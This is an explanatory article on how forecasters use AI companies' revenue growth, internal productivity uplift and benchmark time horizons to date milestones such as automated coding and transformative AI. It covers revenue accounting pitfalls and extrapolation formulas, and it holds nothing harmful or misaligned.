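# Revenue, usage and productivity gains as evidence in AI timeline forecasts

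## What the indicators are and what they are asked to predict

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as doing all of a company's programming or changing the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. For a long time forecasters had little evidence, so they surveyed experts, compared the computing power of machines with that of the brain, or argued from general principles. By 2025 AI had become a large industry, and the companies that make it had begun to use it heavily in their own work. Forecasters could now also use AI's revenue, its number of users and how much faster it makes the people who work with it.

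A timeline is usually a probability distribution, and its spread can matter more than its median. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) compares forecasts for one milestone. Daniel Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving by November 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Eli Lifland's 50% date was January 2030, about two years later than Kokotajlo's, but Lifland's 90% date was October 2070. All three authors work at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, and their dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

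### The milestones

People who disagree about AI timelines are often predicting different events. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of every occupation.

The nearest milestone that the AI Futures Project forecasts is the Automated Coder (AC). *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. An AI that writes nearly all of a company's code still fails this test if the work would stall without engineers to direct it. The group's forecasting model uses a stricter definition, in which the AI alone, using no more than 5% of the company's computing power, must be as productive as all the company's human coders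 working without AI.

Besides coding, AI research requires choosing which experiments to run and learning the right things from them, a skill that forecasters call research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has this skill as well as coding ability. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe SAR as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is more advanced still, and is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the group's model, this means an AI that could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

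Transformative AI is a different kind of milestone because it is defined by its effects. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which started from the computing power it would take to train a human brain, defined it as AI with at least as big an impact as the Industrial Revolution and gave a median date of 2050. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, distinguishes the time until a system with particular abilities exists from the time until it has some impact in the physical world. An AC or a SAR could exist inside one company before the public knew of it, and transformative AI could follow soon after or years later. Revenue is mostly evidence about the impact, while uplift is mostly evidence about when the system will exist.

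### From revenue to a share of the economy

Revenue is used as evidence because a firm that spends $1 million a year on AI presumably expects at least that much value from it, so AI companies' sales are a rough lower bound on the value of what AI does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, argues that if price differs from value, it is probably lower, because competition from open-source models is fierce. If sales keep multiplying, they must eventually rival the output of the whole economy, and an industry of that size would be transformative by any definition. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project extrapolated from annual revenue of about $20 billion, growing 4.1x a year, and reached $100 trillion around the end of 2031.

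That is a 5,000-fold rise, and the group admitted that the method is somewhat silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector has levelled off. It argued that AI might be the exception because it can, in principle, do everything. Nobody knows, either, what revenue would go with a given level of ability. For coding alone, a LessWrong comment on *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) proposed using the point when AI coding revenue looks set to pass the combined income of all software engineers.

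The revenue figures in such arguments are nearly always run rates. A run rate, or annualized revenue, is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. In early February 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had a run rate of over $2.5 billion, or about $210 million a month. The product was only nine months old, so it must have taken in far less than $2.5 billion in total.

### From uplift to faster research

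The other line of reasoning is based on uplift among the AI companies' own staff. Uplift is the factor by which AI raises a worker's output. An engineer who does in one week what would have taken two without AI has an uplift of 2x, and 1x means that AI makes no difference. Ajeya Cotra now works at METR, an independent organisation that tests what AI systems can do. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that an uplift of 10x is like giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes. She notes that this is more than a team of ten would achieve, because ten people never get ten times as much done per hour as one.

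Faster staff can bring a milestone closer because researchers spend their time looking for better ways to train models. Each improvement lets a company get the same performance from less computing power, so Anthropic has sometimes called these improvements compute multipliers. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the compute multipliers. If a company trains its next model with three times the computing power, and its new methods need only half as much power for the same result, effective compute rises sixfold. More effective compute gives more capable models, which make the staff faster still, so the AC or SAR arrives sooner.

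Much of a gain in worker productivity does not carry over into faster AI progress. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and writing code faster does not give them more of it. Training compute also grows at a pace that does not depend on how productive the staff are. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. Cotra roughly estimates that AI may need to give staff an uplift of about 10x to keep overall progress at twice its former pace, though substantially more or less is plausible. A forecaster who treats a 2x uplift as a doubling of the speed of AI progress therefore greatly overestimates the speedup.

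Estimating effective compute requires a measure of capability, because a new method can be said to reach the same result with half the computing power only if the two models are equally capable. The AI Futures Project uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the current score at 161 and the current gain at 15 points a year, so at that pace a model scoring 146 is about a year behind. Annualized revenue at the leading AI developer had grown tenfold for every 15 points of ECI, and a forecaster can use that relation to predict revenue from projected ECI instead of from the date. A slowdown in data center building would then slow forecast revenue growth as well as forecast capability growth.

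### Why benchmarks were not enough

The AI Futures Project originally dated the AC from a single benchmark trend, METR's time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The AI itself may need only a few minutes. METR estimates the human time for each task, fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to that time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

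Forecasters can extrapolate this steady trend, but they also need an endpoint, and it is unclear what horizon would amount to an AC. Kokotajlo asked in December 2025 whether a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would be enough, or whether it would take 100 years. Those answers are about ten doublings apart, which is more than three years of progress even at a fast four months per doubling. A few months later Kokotajlo cut the requirement from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. The revision may have been sensible, but it was a judgment that no measurement could have settled.

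The shape of the trend is just as contentious. On the natural reading of a time horizon, a company is better off hiring a person for tasks much longer than the horizon and using the model for much shorter ones. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length would then have an infinite horizon, which a plain exponential, doubling at fixed intervals, never reaches. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore favour a superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the last. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), pointed out that the one parameter governing this in the AI Futures Model could move the forecast date of the AC from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspects that time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the parameter, and that even rough estimates of uplift could give much narrower ranges.

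Time horizons are also hard to measure for the most capable models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the test had few tasks left that were hard enough for the model. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Horizons also depend on the kind of work and the reliability required. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026 AIs would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but that their horizon at 90% reliability would be more like hours or days.

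Uplift has a more natural end point. Lifland and colleagues take an AC to correspond to an uplift of about 20x, against 32x in their full model. If uplift doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo assumes, it would grow from 20x to 32x in less than four months. However, uplift is harder to measure than time horizon, which has other faults. For the first half of 2026, Lifland and colleagues had to reconcile a METR study that found an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x, which METR thought too low, with a survey of Anthropic's staff that averaged 4x.

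### When an observation counts as evidence

A leading indicator changes before the thing a forecaster wants to predict, and a lagging indicator changes after it. The same number can be either, depending on the target. Revenue lags behind capability, since a company has to release a model and customers have to find uses for it before anyone pays. METR found in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI was speeding up the company's research, and The Indian Express noted in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) that the models responsible were unreleased, so they were changing the pace of research before they had earned anything from customers. But revenue is a leading indicator of transformative AI, because it rises while most of the economy has changed little, and it pays for the chips that train the next models.

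Whether an indicator leads or lags, it is evidence only so far as the observation is likelier under one timeline than under another:

*odds on short timelines after the observation = odds before it × (probability of the observation if timelines are short ÷ probability of the observation if timelines are long)*

In December 2025 Kokotajlo applied this rule to revenue in advance, saying that growth of 4x or more in 2026 would point to shorter timelines and growth of 2x or less to longer ones. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a forecaster starts at even odds and thinks 4x growth has a 60% chance if timelines are short and a 20% chance if they are long. Seeing 4x growth would triple the odds of short timelines, raising their probability from 50% to 75%. If the forecaster instead thought 4x growth had a 50% chance even on long timelines, because businesses are still finding uses for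 the models they already have, the same growth would raise the probability only to about 55%. Most disputes over what revenue shows are about how likely such growth is if timelines are long.

The rule also works in the other direction. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. Progress was somewhat faster than its historical rate, but there were no very large jumps. An eight-hour horizon would have been much more likely if progress were very fast than if it were slow, so its absence was evidence against very fast progress.

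METR's assessment of Anthropic produced a far bigger revision. METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was responsible for a 1.7x speed-up. Three months earlier, even their model's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 below 4%. They then applied the likelihood rule mechanically, keeping only the model's simulated futures that matched the new figure, and the median date for a SAR among these was February 2027. But a result that was so unlikely under the model may mean that the model is wrong, in which case the remaining futures could mislead too. The group looked for the fault and reached no firm conclusion. Its members' overall forecast was only that a SAR would probably arrive sometime in 2027.

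Mowshowitz puts that chance a little under 50%. He was puzzled that METR's assessment changed people's views so much when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. Forecasters who already believed the companies would have expected roughly what METR found, but those who had discounted the companies' statements as marketing had good reason to change their views. However, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders must largely trust METR's reading of it.

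## Assembling a revenue series that can be compared over time

Outsiders can check a company's revenue more easily than what it says about its own research. In October 2026 Anthropic published its accounts, which it had to file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. But published figures for AI revenue do not all measure the same thing. Some are run rates, others are totals for a year of actual sales, and the two largest companies account differently for sales through cloud platforms. A growth rate is meaningful only if the forecaster uses the same measure and accounting treatment for every date in the series.

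### Which companies to include

A single company's growth partly reflects customers who switch from a rival. Anthropic's run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, and in 2026 it overtook OpenAI, which had been several times larger. In *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), Josh You and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI therefore add the two companies' revenue together, so spending that moves between them doesn't change the total. The table follows their combined series and adds a row for the end of September 2026. All figures are run rates.

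| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined | Growth, as an annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | – | – | $2.1 billion | – |
| Start of 2025 | about $5.5 billion | $1 billion | $6.5 billion | 3.1x |
| Start of 2026 | $21.4 billion | $9 billion | $30 billion | 4.7x |
| August 2026 | over $40 billion | $65 billion | $105 billion | 7.5x |
| End of September 2026 | nearly $50 billion | $71 billion | about $121 billion | 6.3x |

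The rates for 2026 measure growth since January. The combined run rate rose 3.5-fold by August, in about seven and a half months, which is a pace of 7.5x a year. If the same rise had taken a few weeks longer, the pace would be 6.3x. You and Bye warn against taking such short-period rates literally, because press reports seldom give exact dates for their figures. The August total, for instance, combines Anthropic's figure for the end of July with one that OpenAI reached in August.

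The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic gives a rough picture of the market for the most advanced models. Every other company that mainly develops models, including the Chinese laboratories and France's Mistral, had a revenue run rate below $1 billion in Epoch AI's most recent figures. The total leaves out Google, whose AI sales are part of a much larger business. If OpenAI and Anthropic were winning customers from Google, their combined revenue would grow faster than total spending on AI.

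### Run rate or recognized revenue

Recognized revenue is what a company has earned in a given period under accounting rules, but each company chooses its own formula for its run rate. According to Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, quoted in a 2026 blog post by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and its monthly subscription income by 12, then adds the results.

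For a fast-growing company, recognized revenue for a year is far below the year-end run rate. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* gives Anthropic's recognized revenue for 2025 as $4.59 billion, about half its year-end run rate, because the total includes the early months, when sales were small.

Run rate and recognized revenue also grow at different speeds. Anthropic's run rate rose 9x during 2025, while its recognized revenue for the year was about 12x that of 2024. The worst mistake is to mix the two measures. Recognized revenue for 2024 was a little under $400 million, so a forecaster who divided the run rate at the end of 2025 by that figure would get growth of about 23x, far more than either measure grew.

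Run rates are more current than recognized revenue and are available for earlier dates and for companies that publish no accounts, but recognized revenue is harder to inflate. A sensible approach is to build the series from run rates and check it against recognized revenue where companies report it.

### What one quarter of growth is worth

Anthropic amended its filing on November 2, 2026 to add its third quarter. Revenue was $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the second quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Growth had fallen to 47% from 144% the quarter before. To turn a quarterly rate into an annual one, a forecaster compounds it four times:

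*annual growth = (1 + quarterly growth)⁴*

Annualizing the third quarter's growth gives 1.47⁴, or about 4.7x a year. Annualizing the second quarter's gives 2.44⁴, or about 35x, which is more than seven times as high even though the two quarters are adjacent and from the same company.

Earlier quarters help explain the difference. ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) gives revenue of $1.38 billion for the third quarter of 2025 and $2.545 billion for the first nine months of that year. Subtracting the nine-month total from full-year revenue leaves about $2.05 billion for the fourth quarter.

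| Quarter | Recognized revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Same growth kept up for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $1.38 billion | – | – |
| Fourth, 2025 | $2.05 billion | 48% | 4.8x |
| First, 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% | 29x |
| Second, 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% | 35x |
| Third, 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% | 4.7x |

Anthropic's growth slowed in late 2026 to almost exactly its pace at the end of 2025, after two quarters of much faster growth. A forecaster who extrapolated the 48% growth of late 2025 would have expected revenue of about $6.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, well under half the actual figure, while one who extrapolated the 144% growth would have expected $28 billion. Revenue rose 12.3x over the full year, which describes what happened much better than any of the four annualized rates.

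Compounding also magnifies small disturbances, and this quarter had several. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that rivals' models were relatively stronger for a while, and mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter. In August, Anthropic also cut off customers for breaking its terms. Grandhi (2026), in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*, reports the company's estimate that those customers had supplied 5–7% of revenue from January to September. The ban reduced revenue, but it cannot account for the slowdown. Even if it cost Anthropic a tenth of the quarter's sales, growth without it would have been about 63%.

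Supply can also limit revenue. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic told investors demand for its models had consistently exceeded its available computing power. A quarter's growth may therefore depend on when new data centers came online, and outsiders cannot separate this effect from demand using the filing.

Revenue forecasts based on the filing depend heavily on the growth assumption. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) measured eight growth rates from the filing's six quarters of history, and the slowest put next year's revenue at about $193 billion. Carrying the third quarter's slowdown forward instead gave about $82 billion. Six quarters are too few to choose between these estimates.

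### Checking reported run rates

Most points in any long series come from journalists' sources. Epoch AI builds its database from company statements and from outlets such as The Information and Bloomberg, then fits a trend to each company's revenue. It put Anthropic's revenue growth at 10x a year (90% confidence interval 8x to 12x). Epoch AI notes that this interval reflects only statistical noise in the data, so it does not allow for the chance that a report was wrong.

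Leaked figures for Anthropic's revenue have been fairly accurate. In August 2026 Fortune (2026) reported second-quarter revenue of $11.5 billion from leaked documents, and Anthropic's filing later gave $11.56 billion. CNA's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* cites an unnamed source for a run rate of $65 billion at the end of July. Third-quarter results provide a check, because four times that quarter's recognized revenue, about $68 billion, should be close to the run rate in mid-August. That is between the $65 billion reported for July and the $71 billion that Anthropic's filing gave for the end of September, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price*, so the leaked figure was about right.

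When sales grow 47% a quarter, a run rate based on the quarter's last month should be about 13% above four times the quarter's revenue, because the last month is the largest. At 144% a quarter, the gap should be about 31%. September's run rate was only 5% above four times the quarter's revenue, so sales must have grown slowly within the quarter. This is consistent with the 9% rise in run rates over the two months to the end of September, a pace of 1.7x a year. Run rates then rose 14% in October alone, to $81 billion, a pace of almost 5x a year.

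When the gap is larger than growth can explain, the run rate may include sales that the company has not yet earned under accounting rules or a burst of usage that did not last, or the two figures may treat partners' fees differently. The gap alone is not enough to identify the cause, and it is not evidence of deception. A close match confirms that the sales took place, but not that they will continue, since many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract.

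OpenAI has filed only confidentially, so its figures are harder to check. Mint's *OpenAI's revenue run rate is $20 billion lower than reported* gives OpenAI's second-quarter revenue as $6.7 billion, or about $27 billion a year. To reach a run rate above $40 billion by August, OpenAI's sales would have needed to grow by half in under three months. That is possible, since several reports describe fast growth in its coding tools over the summer.

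In late September several outlets reported that OpenAI's run rate was about $70 billion, but on October 8 the Financial Times reported from investor documents that it was approaching $50 billion. Accounts of the error differ. According to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*, investors heard that revenue had grown 70% and applied this to August's $40 billion. If September's figure was nearly $50 billion, the 70% must have been growth from about $29 billion. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* cites a source who told CNBC that the higher figure counted gross revenue from partnerships, to make OpenAI comparable with Anthropic.

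Either way, a forecaster who used the first reports would have overestimated combined revenue at the end of September by about $20 billion. Growth since January would have looked like 7.7x a year instead of 6.3x.

The press also reports companies' revenue projections, which do not belong in the series. In November 2025 Anthropic expected revenue of up to $70 billion in 2028, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Banks on Increased AI Demand for 28% Growth Jump*. Anthropic's run rate passed that level in September 2026, and by then its projection for 2028 had risen to $190–200 billion.

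### Gross and net sales through cloud platforms

Many businesses buy Anthropic's Claude models through their existing Amazon, Google or Microsoft accounts. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Anthropic records the whole price as revenue and the fee as a marketing cost, arguing that it sets the price and delivers the service. OpenAI records only the share it receives. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), OpenAI has complained to investors that Anthropic's method inflates revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replies that it follows established accounting practice.

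According to the filing, sales through cloud marketplaces came to $2.16 billion in 2025, or 47% of Anthropic's revenue, and the platforms kept about $351 million (16%) of those sales. As a rough correction, subtracting these fees lowers Anthropic's revenue for the year by about 8%.

The adjustment has since grown. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that fees to Anthropic's sales partners were $2.7 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, an increase equal to about 17% of the half-year's $16.3 billion revenue. If the same share applied in September, Anthropic's run rate of $71 billion would be about $59 billion on OpenAI's basis, still ahead of OpenAI's nearly $50 billion but by much less.

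The choice between gross and net revenue affects the growth rate only if fees change as a share of sales. The share of Anthropic's revenue that came through cloud partners rose from 11% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, and the fees have risen as well. Between 2025 and the first half of 2026, gross revenue grew about a tenth more than net revenue. That difference is small when revenue is growing several-fold a year, so a forecaster can estimate growth from the combined series without correcting it. The correction matters more for comparing the two companies, or for measuring AI revenue against the size of the economy.

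### Counting each dollar once

A customer's payment can appear as revenue at several companies in turn. Snowflake, which sells data storage and analysis to businesses, agreed in December 2025 to buy $200 million of services from Anthropic, according to Blocks and Files' *Snowflake leans into Claude with $200M Anthropic spend as growth holds* (2025). Snowflake uses Claude in an AI agent that it sells to its customers. Anthropic pays Amazon for computing power, and Amazon buys chips from Nvidia.

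Suppose, with made-up numbers, that customers pay the app company $100. The app company pays $60 of that to the model company, which pays $35 to the cloud company, which pays $20 to the chip maker. The four companies' revenues add up to $215, though customers spent only $100. Counting only what the final customers pay gives the correct total of $100. So does subtracting from each company's revenue what it pays to the next, then adding up the remaining $40, $25, $15 and $20.

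Chip sales are an especially poor proxy for AI companies' revenue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent 55 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue, but less than a third of that spending went to serving customers. Most of the rest went to training and research for later models. Anthropic also buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Chip makers' revenue therefore reflects AI companies' expected sales as well as their current ones, and it would rise even if those expectations turned out to be wrong.

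You and Bye cite an estimate for the whole generative AI industry that removes this duplication. Exponential View, a research publication, put the industry's revenue at about $175 billion a year in June 2026, and by late August it was approaching $200 billion. World output was about $118 trillion in 2025, so the industry's revenue was under 0.2% of that. OpenAI and Anthropic made up a little over half of the industry's revenue.

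A forecast can start from either total, but a series must use the same one throughout. Switching from the two companies' $105 billion to the industry's nearly $200 billion would make revenue appear to nearly double within a month.

### Customers who are also investors or suppliers

The companies that sell Claude also finance Anthropic. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and has committed up to $15 billion more. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and $114.5 billion with Google by 2033. When Anthropic went public, it arranged a separate $26 billion sale of shares to partners including Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Critics call these arrangements circular because the same companies put money into Anthropic and receive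 money from it.

Circular deals distort sales of cloud services and chips far more than sales of AI models, because the invested money returns to the investor as revenue. If Amazon invests $5 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on Amazon's computing power, Amazon's revenue rises by $5 billion and Anthropic's does not change.

The same doubt would apply to Anthropic's revenue only where an investor or supplier buys Claude for its own use. Anthropic's filing lists the cloud companies as customers, but the 48% of revenue that came through them in the first half of 2026 was mostly from purchases that other businesses made on their platforms. Press accounts of the filing give no separate figure for what the cloud companies bought for themselves.

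The largest customers' share of revenue gives some idea of how big the problem could be. In 2025, two customers that the filing does not name each supplied 12% of revenue. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that in the first nine months of 2026 no customer supplied more than 10%, and the top five together supplied about 25%. Even if all five were investors or suppliers, which nobody has reported, removing them would reduce revenue for those nine months from $33.2 billion to about $25 billion, still nearly ten times the company's total revenue in the same months of 2025.

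Outsiders cannot yet make even this rough calculation for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* estimated that OpenAI's large deals with the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom would involve spending of about $1.3 trillion within a decade. The CNBC source's explanation of the $68 billion run rate implies that some of OpenAI's revenue also comes through partnerships with such companies, but does not give the amount. OpenAI expects to list its shares in 2027 and would have to publish its accounts first.

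## Turning revenue growth into a date

In August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of about $105 billion, which was growing several-fold a year. To get a date from these figures, a forecaster needs to estimate how much revenue would accompany the milestone being forecast and how long the growth will last.

### Constant growth

If revenue grows by the same factor every year, the number of years to a target is

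*t = ln(target ÷ current revenue) ÷ ln(annual growth factor)*

where ln is the natural logarithm. Logarithms turn repeated multiplication into addition, so the formula divides the distance to the target by the distance that revenue covers in a year.

A target of $10 trillion is about a twelfth of world output. Revenue would have to rise 95-fold from $105 billion to reach it. If revenue triples every year, that takes ln 95 / ln 3, or about 4.1 years.

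| Growth each year | Years to $10 trillion | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | 2.0 | August 2028 |
| 5x | 2.8 | June 2029 |
| 3x | 4.1 | October 2030 |
| 2x | 6.6 | March 2033 |

The two companies' combined revenue grew 3.1x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025, so the last row already assumes a marked slowdown.

Errors in current revenue have little effect on the date. At 3x a year, a $20 billion mistake like the one in September's reports about OpenAI moves it by two months. Starting from the whole industry's $200 billion instead of the two companies' $105 billion moves it by seven months. Raising the target to $100 trillion adds 2.1 years, and cutting growth from 3x to 2x adds 2.4, so the forecaster should spend the most effort on the growth rate and the target.

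### Growth that slows

Few forecasters expect a constant growth rate. A simple way to model a slowdown is to make each year's logarithmic growth (the logarithm of that year's growth factor) a fixed fraction of the last. With a first year of 3x and a fraction of 70%, revenue grows 2.2x in the second year, 1.7x in the third and 1.5x in the fourth. The run rate goes from $105 billion to $315 billion, $680 billion, $1.2 trillion and $1.7 trillion. The yearly logarithms never add up to more than ln 3 ÷ (1 − 0.7), or 3.66, which is a 39-fold rise, so revenue levels off near $4 trillion and never reaches $10 trillion.

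If T is the time to the target at constant growth and f is the fraction, the slowed version takes

*t = ln(1 − (1 − f) × T) ÷ ln f*

years. When (1 − f) × T is 1 or more, the first logarithm does not exist and revenue never gets there. The table gives the years from $105 billion to $10 trillion.

| First year's growth | No slowdown | f = 90% | f = 80% | f = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
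| 5x | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| 3x | 4.1 | 5.1 | 7.9 | never |
| 2x | 6.6 | 10.2 | never | never |

A forecaster who starts from 10x growth can mostly ignore the slowdown, because revenue reaches $10 trillion before the slowdown has much effect. At 3x, revenue reaches $10 trillion only if f is above 76%. We can't estimate f from the revenue series, because combined growth sped up in both 2025 and 2026, so a fit to those years would put f above 100%.

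Growth may also slow as a company's revenue rises, rather than over time. In a comment on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (Schubert, 2026), Josh You quoted figures from the investor ICONIQ that fast-growing software companies' growth rates tend to fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. If growth falls by a third at each doubling, each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the one before. Revenue growing 3x a year doubles in under eight months, but with this slowdown the 6.6 doublings to $10 trillion would take about 17 years. If growth halves at each doubling, they would take about 60 years.

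OpenAI and Anthropic have not followed this pattern so far. Their combined revenue doubled four times between the start of 2025 and August 2026. If growth had fallen by a third with each doubling, it would have dropped from 3.1x a year to about 1.25x, but it rose. A few years of record growth do not rule out a slowdown, though, and Anthropic expects one. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* that the company has warned investors that its run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

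### Published extrapolations

You and Bye start from the revenue of the whole generative AI industry, which is already around a thousandth of the world economy. At 3x growth a year, or roughly 10x every two years, that revenue would rise a thousandfold in about six years, by 2032. They call this a very naive calculation and "not really a reasonable forecast". Their point is that either growth slows within six years or AI will have reshaped the entire economy.

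You and Bye think it natural to expect growth to fall from 3x a year to 2x, then to 50%, and finally to the 20–30% of mature technology companies. They also suggest that the 2026 acceleration could be temporary. ChatGPT's launch raised OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold in a year, and growth then dropped to 3x a year. Coding agents may have given the industry a similar one-time boost, in which case later growth would depend on how many more such boosts follow.

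Ryan Greenblatt set a much lower revenue target in 2025, because AI companies keep only part of the value their products create. Greenblatt assumed that the work people can do remotely is worth about $20 trillion a year and that AI companies would capture 10% of it, so full automation of that work would correspond to about $2 trillion in annual revenue. Growing 3x a year from $20 billion, revenue would reach that target in a little over four years, in late 2029. At the same growth rate but starting from August 2026 revenue, the date is spring 2029 for OpenAI and Anthropic alone and autumn 2028 for the whole industry.

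The 10% is a guess. In a similar calculation for 20% of US output, Greenblatt noted that companies might capture closer to a third of the value, which would add about a year. Greenblatt does not think revenue extrapolation is a great method, and gave only about a 30% chance that revenue would grow at 3x or faster until it reached $2 trillion. Growth might slow if investment runs short, if factories can't make enough chips by about 2029, or if the growth so far has come from a few industries with limited demand. It might also speed up if more useful AI brings in more customers. Greenblatt concluded that the extrapolation makes timelines under four years plausible, but not more likely than not.

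Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, used a similar calculation to argue for longer timelines in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). Erdil based the target on wages. Labor receives about 60% of US output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. Multiplying by four for the whole world gives $30 trillion, which Erdil cut to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. Erdil then extrapolated the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia, which publishes quarterly accounts and sells to nearly every large AI developer. At a constant growth rate, Nvidia's revenue would reach the target in seven or eight years.

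Greenblatt and Erdil put the same value on remote work but get dates several years apart. Much of the gap arises because Erdil requires revenue equal to the full value of the work, while Greenblatt requires only a tenth of it. If revenue triples each year, growing tenfold takes about two years. Greenblatt's assumption seems better for AI companies, because a firm would be unlikely to replace its staff with AI that cost as much as they did.

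Erdil also expected a slowdown. Nvidia's annualized revenue had risen by about $20 billion each quarter since early 2023, and at that pace it would take centuries to reach $20 trillion. Erdil thought this too pessimistic and chose a path between linear and exponential growth, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling of revenue. The precedent is the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, and has doubled at most twice since, after inflation. Erdil's median estimate for full automation of remote work was about 20 years away, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten.

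The slowdown has not happened so far. Nvidia's revenue kept doubling each year from a base above $100 billion, and AI companies' revenue has grown even faster. But Erdil's forecast covers a much longer period, and the internet's growth also looked unstoppable for ten years. Erdil does expect growth to speed up eventually, but only after AI has automated much of the economy, because Erdil thinks AI research is limited by computing power and data as well as by the number of researchers.

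Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, extrapolates Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about 10x a year for three years and reached roughly $10 billion at the end of 2025. He argues that the leading company's revenue will be between $100 billion and $10 trillion when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. Here AGI means AI that contributes so much to AI research that removing it would slow the work more than removing the humans would. If AGI arrived before revenue reached $100 billion, it would arrive in 2026, which Larsen thought unlikely. A company earning more than $10 trillion would be taking about a tenth of world output, and the AI industry as a whole perhaps half or more, so AGI would surely have arrived already. At 10x a year, Anthropic's revenue would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $10 trillion at the end of 2028.

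Larsen's growth rate has held up well so far, although Larsen expected the trend to slow at some point. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion at the end of October 2026, nine times its level at the start of the year, and at October's pace it would pass $100 billion by the end of December. But the width of Larsen's window also depends on the growth rate, because a hundredfold range takes two years to cross at 10x a year and 4.2 years at 3x. If Anthropic's growth fell to 3x a year now, its run rate would reach $10 trillion in early 2031.

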